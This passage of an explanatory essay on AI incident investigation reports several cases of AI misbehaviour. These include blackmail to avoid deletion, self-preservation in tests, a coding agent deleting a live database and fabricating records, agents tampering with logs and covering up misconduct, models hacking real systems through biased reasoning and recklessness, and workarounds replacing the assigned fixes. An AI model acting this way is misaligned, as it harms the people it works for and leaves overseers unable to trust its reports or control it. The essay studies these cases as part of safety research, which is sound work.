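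The result also depends on the assumption that there are only two causes. Suppose 20 of the 100 overdoses come from screen faults, 60 from human error, and 20 from something that nobody has thought of and the search cannot detect. After a search that finds 60 per cent of screen faults, human error accounts for 60 of the remaining 88 cases, or 68 per cent instead of 91. Bingham faced the same difficulty with the *Popi M*, where the cause might have been a form of wear that no expert had described. The calculation also doesn't apply when both causes are present, for example if a faint decimal point led the pharmacist to misread the dose.

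### Where the prior comes from

A hospital would probably take its prior from its own incident files, which may already record undetected system faults as human error. Suppose screen faults caused 50 of the last 100 overdoses, but investigators found only 40 per cent of those faults and recorded every other overdose as human error. The files would then list 20 faults and 80 human errors, and a new investigator would reasonably start from 20 per cent, although the true rate was 50 per cent.

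After a search that detects 60 per cent of faults finds none, the new investigator would put the probability of human error at 91 per cent, when the correct figure is 71 per cent. If the verdict is then filed as another human error, the next pharmacist will seem slightly more likely to be at fault. Better searches would help with later cases, but they would not correct the old verdicts.

The hospital could keep a separate category for undetermined cases, which would at least stop it from counting failed searches as proof of human error. It could also gather evidence that doesn't depend on old verdicts, for example by filming the screens for a few weeks and comparing the displayed doses with what the pharmacists entered, though this might miss a very rare fault. If the prior remains uncertain, investigators should try several values and report whether their conclusion changes. A finding of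 human error that holds with a prior of 20 per cent but not 50 depends on which prior they chose.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents show that failing to find a system fault can be weak evidence that none exists. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and government files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The six known overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987.

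AECL repeatedly denied that its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could have overdosed patients. After the first accident, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, the engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They redesigned that part and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although AECL told the American regulator that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

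The third patient, in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. Hospital staff wondered whether her heating pad had caused it, but they X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the injury, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown, partly because it trusted AECL's claim that safety had improved.

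The next accident happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip, so she moved the cursor up, corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had given the patient too little radiation. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed a key to continue. The patient had in fact received a massive overdose, and he died five months later.

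Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who received an overdose and died within three weeks.

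The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They eventually reproduced the error and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she finished her correction within that time, part of the software did not register it, so some settings matched the corrected prescription and others matched the old one. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54* preserves the instructions he wrote.

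An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the malfunction the next day but couldn't until Hager explained that he had to work quickly. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

The earlier day of testing therefore had almost no chance of finding the fault, and another month of slow typing would have been no better. In the calculation, a search with a detection rate near zero should leave the probability of a fault almost unchanged. But AECL treated its failure to reproduce the error as strong evidence that the machine was safe. It did not blame the operator, but an investigator who had to choose between the machine and the operator might have blamed her for a typing mistake that any good operator could make and quickly correct.

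A test repeated many times can still miss a fault that depends on timing. In January 1987, a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on those passes the software skipped a check of the turntable's position. The overdose happened because the operator pressed a "set" button during one of those passes. Investigators could not reproduce it, and AECL found the error only when it examined the software, after a week of checking hardware. If each press had a random 1-in-256 chance of triggering the fault, 100 test presses would have had only a 32 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. Testers would have needed about 770 presses for a 95 per cent chance.

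AECL had also excluded the most important kind of fault, remaining programming errors, from its 1983 safety analysis, on the assumption that testing had reduced them. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. In it, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

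Incident records were also a poor guide to how common such faults were. According to Leveson and Turner, a US government study found that the regulator knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The best additional clue came from an older model, the Therac-20, which had the same software error in handling edits but also had separate hardware protection. At the University of Chicago, its fuses kept blowing when new students arrived, because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, so the blown fuses were only a nuisance for years.

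### Toyota

The search for a fault in Toyota's electronic throttle was much better, but people still disagree about what it showed. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls engine power, with electronics. Drivers of various models reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible.

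NASA's report for NHTSA, published in 2011, focused on the 2005 Camry. The engineers had unrestricted access to the design and more than 280,000 lines of software. They used automated tools to look for dangerous paths through the code, modelled the main throttle functions, and tested electrical faults on test benches. They also examined six cars that NHTSA had bought from people who had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification.

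None of these tests made a throttle open wide by itself. The engineers identified two ways this could happen in theory without leaving a fault code in the car's memory. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a press of the pedal, if they had the right resistances and occurred in the right order. Alternatively, the software in the main processor could malfunction and open the throttle while still running the engine normally, and the monitoring system could fail to detect the fault. The engineers found no path in the code that would cause this second failure.

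One owner's faulty pedal contained tin whiskers, thin crystals that can grow on tin-plated metal and conduct electricity. One whisker had caused a partial short circuit, which could make the car jerk forward when the driver pressed the pedal. This was physical evidence of one fault, but a wide-open throttle would have needed a second, very specific fault.

NASA and NHTSA had a good argument that double faults were not causing runaway cars on the road. Pairs of faults that did not quite match the dangerous combination would leave a fault code, and they should be much more common than pairs that did. If double faults were the cause, repair shops should have seen many of these codes. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) found only 404 warranty claims with codes for the pedal signals among 3.4 million Camrys, and no evidence of the double faults.

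That argument doesn't work for a software failure that leaves no code. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) pointed out that the conclusion relied heavily on complaints and warranty repairs. Testing a few cars could not rule out such a failure either. Owners reported unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. Even if an electronic fault caused every reported case, driving six ordinary cars for 10,000 miles each would have only about a 1-in-23,000 chance of revealing one. The chance would be better if some cars were especially prone to the fault, so it made sense to test cars whose owners had complained. But none of the cars NASA examined opened its throttle wide repeatedly on its own.

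NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described, but cautioned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". That caveat is easy to leave out of a summary, and NHTSA's own summary put more emphasis on the absence of any electronic cause.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury considered the same model of car in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout had crashed a 2005 Camry in 2007, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, had died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs who had also studied the source code, testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the software's tasks and leave the throttle open. NASA had noted that the software protected its throttle variables by keeping several copies, but Barr told the jury that some other critical data lacked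 that protection. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

Barr's testimony is a good reason to lower the estimate of how likely NASA's search was to find a dangerous software error. It is weaker evidence of what happened in Bookout's car. As NASA had noted, the recorder in a 2005 Camry did not keep data from before a crash, so neither side's account could be checked against a recording of her pedal use. The jury only had to find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not, and its verdict did not establish that software had caused other crashes.

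Direct evidence from many other crashes indicates that drivers pressed the wrong pedal. In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles after alleged unintended acceleration. Recorders from newer cars indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had either not braked or braked only in the last second or so. In the one exception, the car's floor mat had trapped the pedal. NHTSA checked the recorders against the physical damage and separate instruments on a test track.

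A recorder's accelerator reading could still be wrong if it used the same faulty pedal signal as the engine. The brake reading is more useful, because a driver who was pressing the brake should have activated the brake-light switch. Most complaints also concerned cars that were stationary or moving very slowly, and in NHTSA's tests the brakes could overcome even a wide-open throttle. For those incidents, pedal error is a convincing explanation that doesn't depend on NASA's failure to find a fault.

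Inferring human error is less convincing for the rarer cases in which a car stayed at high speed for a long time. NHTSA thought the most likely cause was floor mats holding down the accelerator. Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles because of trapped or sticking pedals. An investigator who considered only faulty electronics and drivers pressing the wrong pedal would have blamed some drivers for incidents caused by their floor mats.

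The records of past cases have the same problem as the hospital's files. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that NHTSA used criteria from a 1989 government study to separate out complaints in which the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. This is a sensible way to save investigators' time, but if nobody examines the cars in those complaints, the number of complaints is not independent evidence of how common pedal errors are.

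### What makes a failed search strong evidence

A search that finds no fault multiplies the odds of human error relative to system fault by 1 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the chance that the search would have found a real fault. If d is 10 per cent, the odds hardly change, while 60 per cent multiplies them by 2.5 and 90 per cent by ten. A tenfold increase seems a reasonable minimum for calling the evidence strong, so investigators should be able to show that their search would find about nine in ten of the faults that could have caused the incident. The Chinook inspector's belief that he would probably have found traces of a malfunction was useful evidence, but it was an expert's impression, not a measured detection rate.

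One way to measure the detection rate is to plant faults. An outside engineer could put 20 different faults into copies of the hospital's system and delete the same parts of the logs, without telling the investigators what to look for. If they found 12, their estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent. With only 20 faults, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. With an even prior, the probability of human error could then be anywhere from 61 to 84 per cent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because an engineer can plant only kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

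Investigators searching for a fault also have to recreate the conditions of the incident. For the pharmacist, that means the same software version, the same missing kidney results, a busy server and someone working at the speed of a real shift. Replaying an AI system's recorded inputs also requires recreating the original conditions. If the fault might be intermittent, the investigators need enough repetitions to catch it. In a run of 300 tests, a fault that appears in 1 test in 100 would go undetected about 5 per cent of the time, and one that appears in 1 in 1,000 would go undetected about 74 per cent of the time.

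Finally, the investigators should list what they did not examine, such as the display software. They should also ask other hospitals whether the same system has behaved oddly without causing harm, since a pharmacist there may have noticed a wrong dose and corrected it without reporting it.

A search that meets these conditions can make a screen fault unlikely. Investigators should still look for evidence connecting this pharmacist with a misreading, as the cigarette end connected Nulty with the fire. If the pharmacist had handwritten a note that afternoon recording the suggestion as 5 milligrams, it would help settle the question more than another month of tests.

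## Which records can rule out a fault in an AI system?

If the hospital's software had recorded every figure it sent to the pharmacist's screen, one entry reading "5 mg" at the right minute would rule out most of that software as the cause. Poor training data for the AI model or a failed lookup of kidney results would not have mattered if the software still sent the right dose. An entry reading "50 mg" would show that something had gone wrong, but investigators would need many more records to find the cause.

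Clearing an AI system can therefore take fewer records than diagnosing it, as long as the surviving record comes from the right place. Even the "5 mg" entry would clear only the model and the software that passed on its suggestion. The screen might still have shown an old page or a misplaced decimal point.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues distinguish three groups of causes for incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases.

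- **System factors** exist before anyone uses the agent. They include its training data, the human feedback it learned from, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that carries information between the model, its tools and the user.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain false information or an attacker's hidden commands.
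- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent does. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

Ezell and colleagues use the last label only for observable flaws and do not assume that agents think as people do. In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might treat a subscription as a one-time purchase and bill customers only once, or build its own form for card details when a safer one already exists.

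One incident can have causes from every group. If the dosing model received the kidney results but did not use them, that was a cognitive error. Training on too few patients with kidney disease might explain it, and so might a confusingly formatted patient record.

The framework treats the user mainly as a source of instructions and has no category for user mistakes, so investigators would need separate evidence of a misreading. AI Investigations, a website for AI incident investigators, also points out that the framework does not explain how to choose between competing hypotheses.

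### What each missing record hides

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information and mark which group of causes each can help identify. The table applies the most important kinds to the hospital.

| Missing record | Group of causes it helps to test | What investigators could no longer check directly |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Whether the supplier had told the model to assume healthy kidneys |
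| Requests to the model | Contextual | Whether the hospital's software asked for the right drug and patient |
| Outside information | Contextual | Whether the kidney results reached the model |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Whether other software turned a 5 into 50 |
| Reasoning traces | All three | Which facts the model mentioned before it suggested a dose |
| Model's outputs and actions | All three | Whether the model suggested 5 or 50 |
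| Times and identifiers | All three | Whether the results arrived before or after the suggestion |
| Change logs | System | Whether an update that week had introduced the problem |
| Tool errors and state | Contextual | Whether the laboratory database was down |

Losing the model's outputs hinders an investigation the most because they are relevant to every group of faults. Cognitive errors are especially hard to test for without them. If the outputs and reasoning traces are both gone, investigators can do little except run the system again.

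Timestamps can decide a case. If the clocks on the laboratory database and the dosing system differ by two minutes, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model failed to use the kidney results or made its suggestion before they arrived.

Some records can rule out very little. A change log with no entries for the week of an incident would show only that nobody recorded an update that week, and the fault might be years old.

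### Getting the records and trusting them

Investigators' conclusions depend on how much of the system they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has "white-box" access, so it can inspect the training data and the model's internal workings. The firm has "grey-box" access to its logs, prompts and documents, so it can find a corrupted document but not a corrupted model. A regulator with "black-box" access sees only inputs and outputs, and must infer the rest with much less confidence.

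The hospital has grey-box access at best. If its supplier rents the model from an AI company, the supplier is in the same position and may be unable to rule out a fault in the model's training. A coroner might have only the order and some screenshots.

Some of the best evidence also disappears quickly. The full text a model was processing often exists only in working memory, so restarting a frozen system can erase that text. AI Investigations advises people dealing with a harmful agent to revoke its credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only as a last resort. A hospital's IT staff would be tempted to restart a frozen server immediately, and they might be right to do so if patients are waiting.

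Investigators must also establish whether the system could have altered its own records. AI Investigations describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database, fabricated records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems had started to cover up misbehaviour. A program that only suggests doses probably can't edit the hospital's logs, but an agent with broad access to the hospital's servers might be able to. If it could, logs that show no fault would be weak evidence that there was none.

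### Replaying the incident

If the outputs are missing, investigators can try a replay, which means running the same system again on the recorded inputs. They need the same model version, prompts and settings, as well as whatever the tools returned at the time. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices.

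*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating misbehaving models, says that investigating an agent requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the files. These may not be enough if the agent used live services, because a website or database will have changed since the original run. The post suggests that a language model could imitate the services' missing replies. The rerun would be plausible, but investigators could not be sure that it matched the original.

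Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a provider may update its model or switch requests between models without telling customers. If the provider replaced the hospital's model in the week after the overdose, rerunning even perfectly recorded inputs would test the wrong model.

Outputs may still vary when everything in the replay matches the original, because models often choose their words partly at random. AI Investigations therefore treats the result as a rate across repeated replays. If the system suggested 50 in a single replay, that would prove it could make the error, but not that it did so that afternoon.

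A run of clean replays is easy to overrate. If the system fails with probability p, the chance of getting 300 independent replays without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Investigators can find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a run by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After about 300 replays without a failure, investigators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses under the same conditions. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean replays, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean replays.

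Whether a limit of 1 per cent is low enough depends on how often pharmacists misread a correct 5 as 50. If they do so once in 20,000 orders, a system that wrongly suggested 50 once in 100 orders would be a far more common source of overdoses. Investigators would need about 60,000 clean replays to lower the limit to 1 in 20,000, and even that would show only that a system fault was probably no more common than a misreading.

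The replays must also be independent. If the settings make the model give the same answer every time, 300 replays provide no more evidence than one. The result also covers only the conditions that investigators recreated. If they don't know whether the kidney results reached the model, they should run the replays both with and without them. Suppose the model suggests 50 in 290 of 300 replays without the results and in none of 300 with them. Investigators then need to find out whether the lookup worked that afternoon, and the laboratory database may have its own record of that.

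Changing one input at a time can also help identify a cause. The Alignment Forum post cites Hopman and colleagues, who studied why Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in tests where it faced deletion. When they removed an instruction for the model to consider what the situation meant for its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Whoever writes such a prompt can therefore contribute to the behaviour, even though the model produces it.

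### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

People can still disagree about what complete records show. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner built the tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

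People clearly contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in the third party's test environment, while TechSpot reports that Anthropic was party to a misunderstanding and called the incidents a "failure of operational security". The prompts also did not state which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

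The models also contributed. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic named two problems: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

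An investigator who stopped at the misconfiguration would have recorded a human error, and Anthropic came close to doing that. Its first report, on 30 July, followed a review of 141,006 test runs and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment kept the misconfiguration as a cause and added the models' behaviour.

Anthropic had full transcripts of what the models wrote and did, and could rerun the models from chosen points. At one point before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, researchers added evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When researchers stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model did not follow its original plan, but in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for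 a simulated way to do the same thing.

Small changes in the text had large effects. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. A replay of the pharmacist's case from a partly reconstructed prompt could therefore lead investigators to wrongly blame the system or wrongly clear it. The research model usually continued the attack in reruns, which suggests that it had originally stopped partly by luck.

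Finding all the relevant transcripts was also hard. Anthropic's first search missed a set that contained the fourth incident, and the company noticed the gap only when it was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other incidents as severe. However, people could not check every judgement the software made, so the detection rate of this search is also unknown.

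Even with white-box access, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, it had good evidence of a contextual factor and of cognitive errors, but could not determine the system factor behind those errors.

Anthropic was also investigating its own products. Its revised account was more critical of the models than the original, which is some evidence of good faith. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to staff who were free to share confidential information. By late November, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents.

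### The model's own explanation

Anthropic changed its account largely because the July version had relied on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. It later said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis alone.

In one experiment, researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from its incident, without the surrounding text. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 per cent.

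The model's answers to later questions were also unreliable. Researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged that possibility 13 per cent of the time under ordinary questioning, but 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases.

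When a model explains its actions after an incident, it generates new text from the transcript and the question, so the wording of the question can change the explanation. AI Investigations calls such answers "artifacts, not testimony" and tells investigators not to start by asking an agent why it acted. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real.

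Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are useful for suggesting what to test. The Alignment Forum post describes a coding task that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, could finish only by fixing many old errors. In 13 per cent of runs it found a way around them, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as would be expected if the workload was the real reason.

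The post also reviews ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation, such as a model mistaking its situation for a puzzle. Investigators can find a system fault from harmful behaviour alone, but they may need to understand the model's motives to choose a repair.

In the overdose case, a reasoning trace that mentioned a dose of 5 would be some evidence that the model suggested 5, but a record of the figure the model sent to the screen would be much better evidence.

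### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will limit a supplier's freedom to decide what to log, at least for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and to monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
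| 26 | Deployer, such as a hospital | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and authorities |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

Six months would be long enough for an investigation that opened in the sixth week, but it might not be for a patient who first spoke to a lawyer a year later. Article 12 also does not expressly require the log to record what appeared on the screen, so the hospital's log could comply without answering the main question. Technical standards may eventually specify how much detail is enough.

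According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for these duties. Data Protection Report (2026) says the obligations for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to a dosing system that counted as part of a medical device.

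Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the main rules for those systems apply. Providers will generally have 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. Until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

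The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This standard is sensibly low, since authorities need to hear about incidents before anyone has proved what happened. But the provider decides whether the standard is met, and a provider convinced that the pharmacist had misread the screen might see no likely link and send no report. The hospital's separate duty is therefore important.

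As adopted in 2024, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the rules on medical devices. A report of the overdose might therefore go to a different authority, one less interested in how the AI model worked.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also notes that the Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents but does not specifically require them to report what they found. Authorities can investigate for themselves by demanding documents and datasets, inspecting premises without warning and, under certain conditions, obtaining source code. However, they may not have the staff to do this for one patient's overdose.

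### Who should investigate

A company that investigates its own system has the best access but also a conflict of interest. Several researchers therefore want outside investigators, but they disagree about how much power those investigators should have.

METR made its proposal in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wants. Outside researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would lead the most serious investigations, or at least review them.

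METR and its partners soon tried a smaller version. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. The investigators still found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, which outsiders could not have learned from public information. But a company that sets the dates can keep related events out of an investigation, even if it is honest about everything within those dates.

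Other proposals would give investigators legal powers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting a government agency obtain all the information it needs to find the root cause, then order the company to improve its security and safety measures. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a milder idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish.

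| Investigator | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposed outside researchers | Models, transcripts, staff and training data | Depends on the company's agreement |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | The same as an employee | Can publish findings |
| Proposed national security incident agency | Everything needed to find the root cause | Can demand evidence and order changes |
| AI Act market surveillance authorities | Documents, datasets, premises and sometimes source code | Can demand evidence and enforce the Act |
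| AI Act scientific panel | No independent right to demand access | Can raise concerns about general-purpose models |
| NTSB, for comparison | Accident sites, flight logs, maintenance records and staff | Can investigate but not make safety rules |

An agency that can both investigate and order changes would get repairs made faster, but employees may say less to an investigator who could also penalise their company. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis wants the EU to follow aviation more closely by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. This approach seems better for incidents like the overdose, where investigators need candid answers from both the hospital and the supplier.

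None of these proposals appears to set a standard of proof. AI Investigations wrote in mid-2026 that the field had no shared evidence standard, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list such standards among the field's unsolved problems, particularly for investigators with black-box access. Even investigators with a complete transcript would still need a threshold like the ATSB's 66 per cent.

The United States has so far concentrated on disclosure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website when a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. In November, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a review board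 for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Patients may reasonably object to a second copy of their medical details in an AI supplier's logs. Redaction protects them, but it can ruin a replay. If someone removes the kidney results from the log, investigators can no longer test how the model responded to them.

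Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators who need them. Developers would delete logs after a set period, longer for riskier uses, unless an incident required them to keep the logs. The hospital could also keep the medical details in its own records and have the AI log store only a reference to the exact version that the model read. That works only if the hospital preserves old versions, because a corrected kidney result would otherwise replace the one the model read.

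Suppliers worry that investigators will expose their trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose supervised access at the company's offices, or a special interface through which investigators can test a model without taking a copy. These arrangements protect the company but make the findings harder for others to check. A regulator with exclusive access may also lack the expertise to analyse an AI incident. Ezell and colleagues therefore want protocols such as publishing part of the data, which would at least let outside experts look for mistakes.

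The record that matters most in the pharmacist's case would cost little to store. Suppose a hospital has 100 pharmacists who each handle 320 orders a day, and the system stores 200 bytes for each order, enough for the time, the drug, the displayed dose and a few identifiers. That comes to 6.4 megabytes a day, or about 2.3 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Full transcripts of agents that work for hours take far more space, and analysing them requires skilled people. METR accepts that a thorough investigation could last weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

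Fear of liability may be harder to overcome than any of these costs. Ezell and colleagues warn that organisations unsure of their legal position may avoid documenting or sharing what happened. Keeping reports out of liability claims would encourage them to be open, but if the protection covered everything, a patient might be unable to get the logs needed for a claim. A narrower rule could protect what staff tell safety investigators while leaving the ordinary logs available to courts. The pharmacist could then admit to being tired without giving the supplier a defence, and the supplier could not keep its display records from the patient by giving them to an investigator first.

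## How the cost of a wrong finding sets the standard

A hospital often has to act before investigators have the records they want. Suppose the pharmacist's logs stay lost and a month of weak testing finds no fault. By the earlier calculation, the probability is then 82 per cent that the pharmacist misread the screen and 18 per cent that the screen was wrong. The hospital must still decide whether to discipline the pharmacist and whether to repair the software. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, suggests setting a separate standard for each decision, according to how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

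### Weighing two mistakes

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied decision theory to trials in a 1968 article, and Cullison published a similar analysis a year later. The rule that came out of this work compares two mistakes: acting on a claim that is false, and failing to act on one that is true. Let P be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of acting wrongly, and F the cost of wrongly failing to act. Someone who acts will be wrong with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − P) × A. The expected cost of not acting is P × F. Acting is the better choice when

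(1 − P) × A < P × F,

which rearranges to

P > A ÷ (A + F).

*The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), an Australian law journal article, gives the same formula in a slightly different form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) works through two examples. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent.

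Some later writers also count the benefits of right decisions. The formula still works if A and F measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision. For a repair, F is then the harm a missed fault later causes, minus the repair bill the hospital avoided.

Doctors already reason in roughly this way. They consider how likely the disease is, what the treatment does for people who have it, and what it does to people who don't, so they need less certainty to prescribe a mild drug than to amputate. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) points out that nobody would choose a treatment by declaring it better for ten healthy patients to suffer side effects than for one sick patient to go untreated, or the reverse.

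The formula uses the harm a wrong finding would do to set the threshold for a decision, without changing what anyone should believe. The probability that the pharmacist misread the screen is 82 per cent whether the hospital is considering dismissal or an informal talk. This answers an objection in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of teaching notes on Kaplan's article, that jurors are supposed to find the truth, not to maximise anyone's welfare. Investigators can report the probability, and each decision maker can then apply a suitable threshold. This also avoids the distorted accident statistics that made the ATSB wary of *Briginshaw*.

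### Blame and repair on the same evidence

Suppose that 82 of 100 pharmacists in exactly this position misread the screen, and that wrongly blaming one is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing one. If the hospital blames all 100, it blames 18 wrongly, which does 18 × 9 = 162 units of harm. If it blames nobody, it wrongly clears 82, which does 82 units of harm. Blaming nobody is therefore better, although it produces far more mistakes. Blame becomes the better choice only when the probability that a pharmacist misread the screen exceeds 90 per cent.

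Now suppose that missing a real fault costs twenty times as much as an unnecessary repair. Repairing the software in all 100 cases means 82 unnecessary repairs, which cost 82 units. Repairing it in none leaves 18 real faults, which cost 18 × 20 = 360 units. The threshold for repair is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent, and the probability of a screen fault is well above it.

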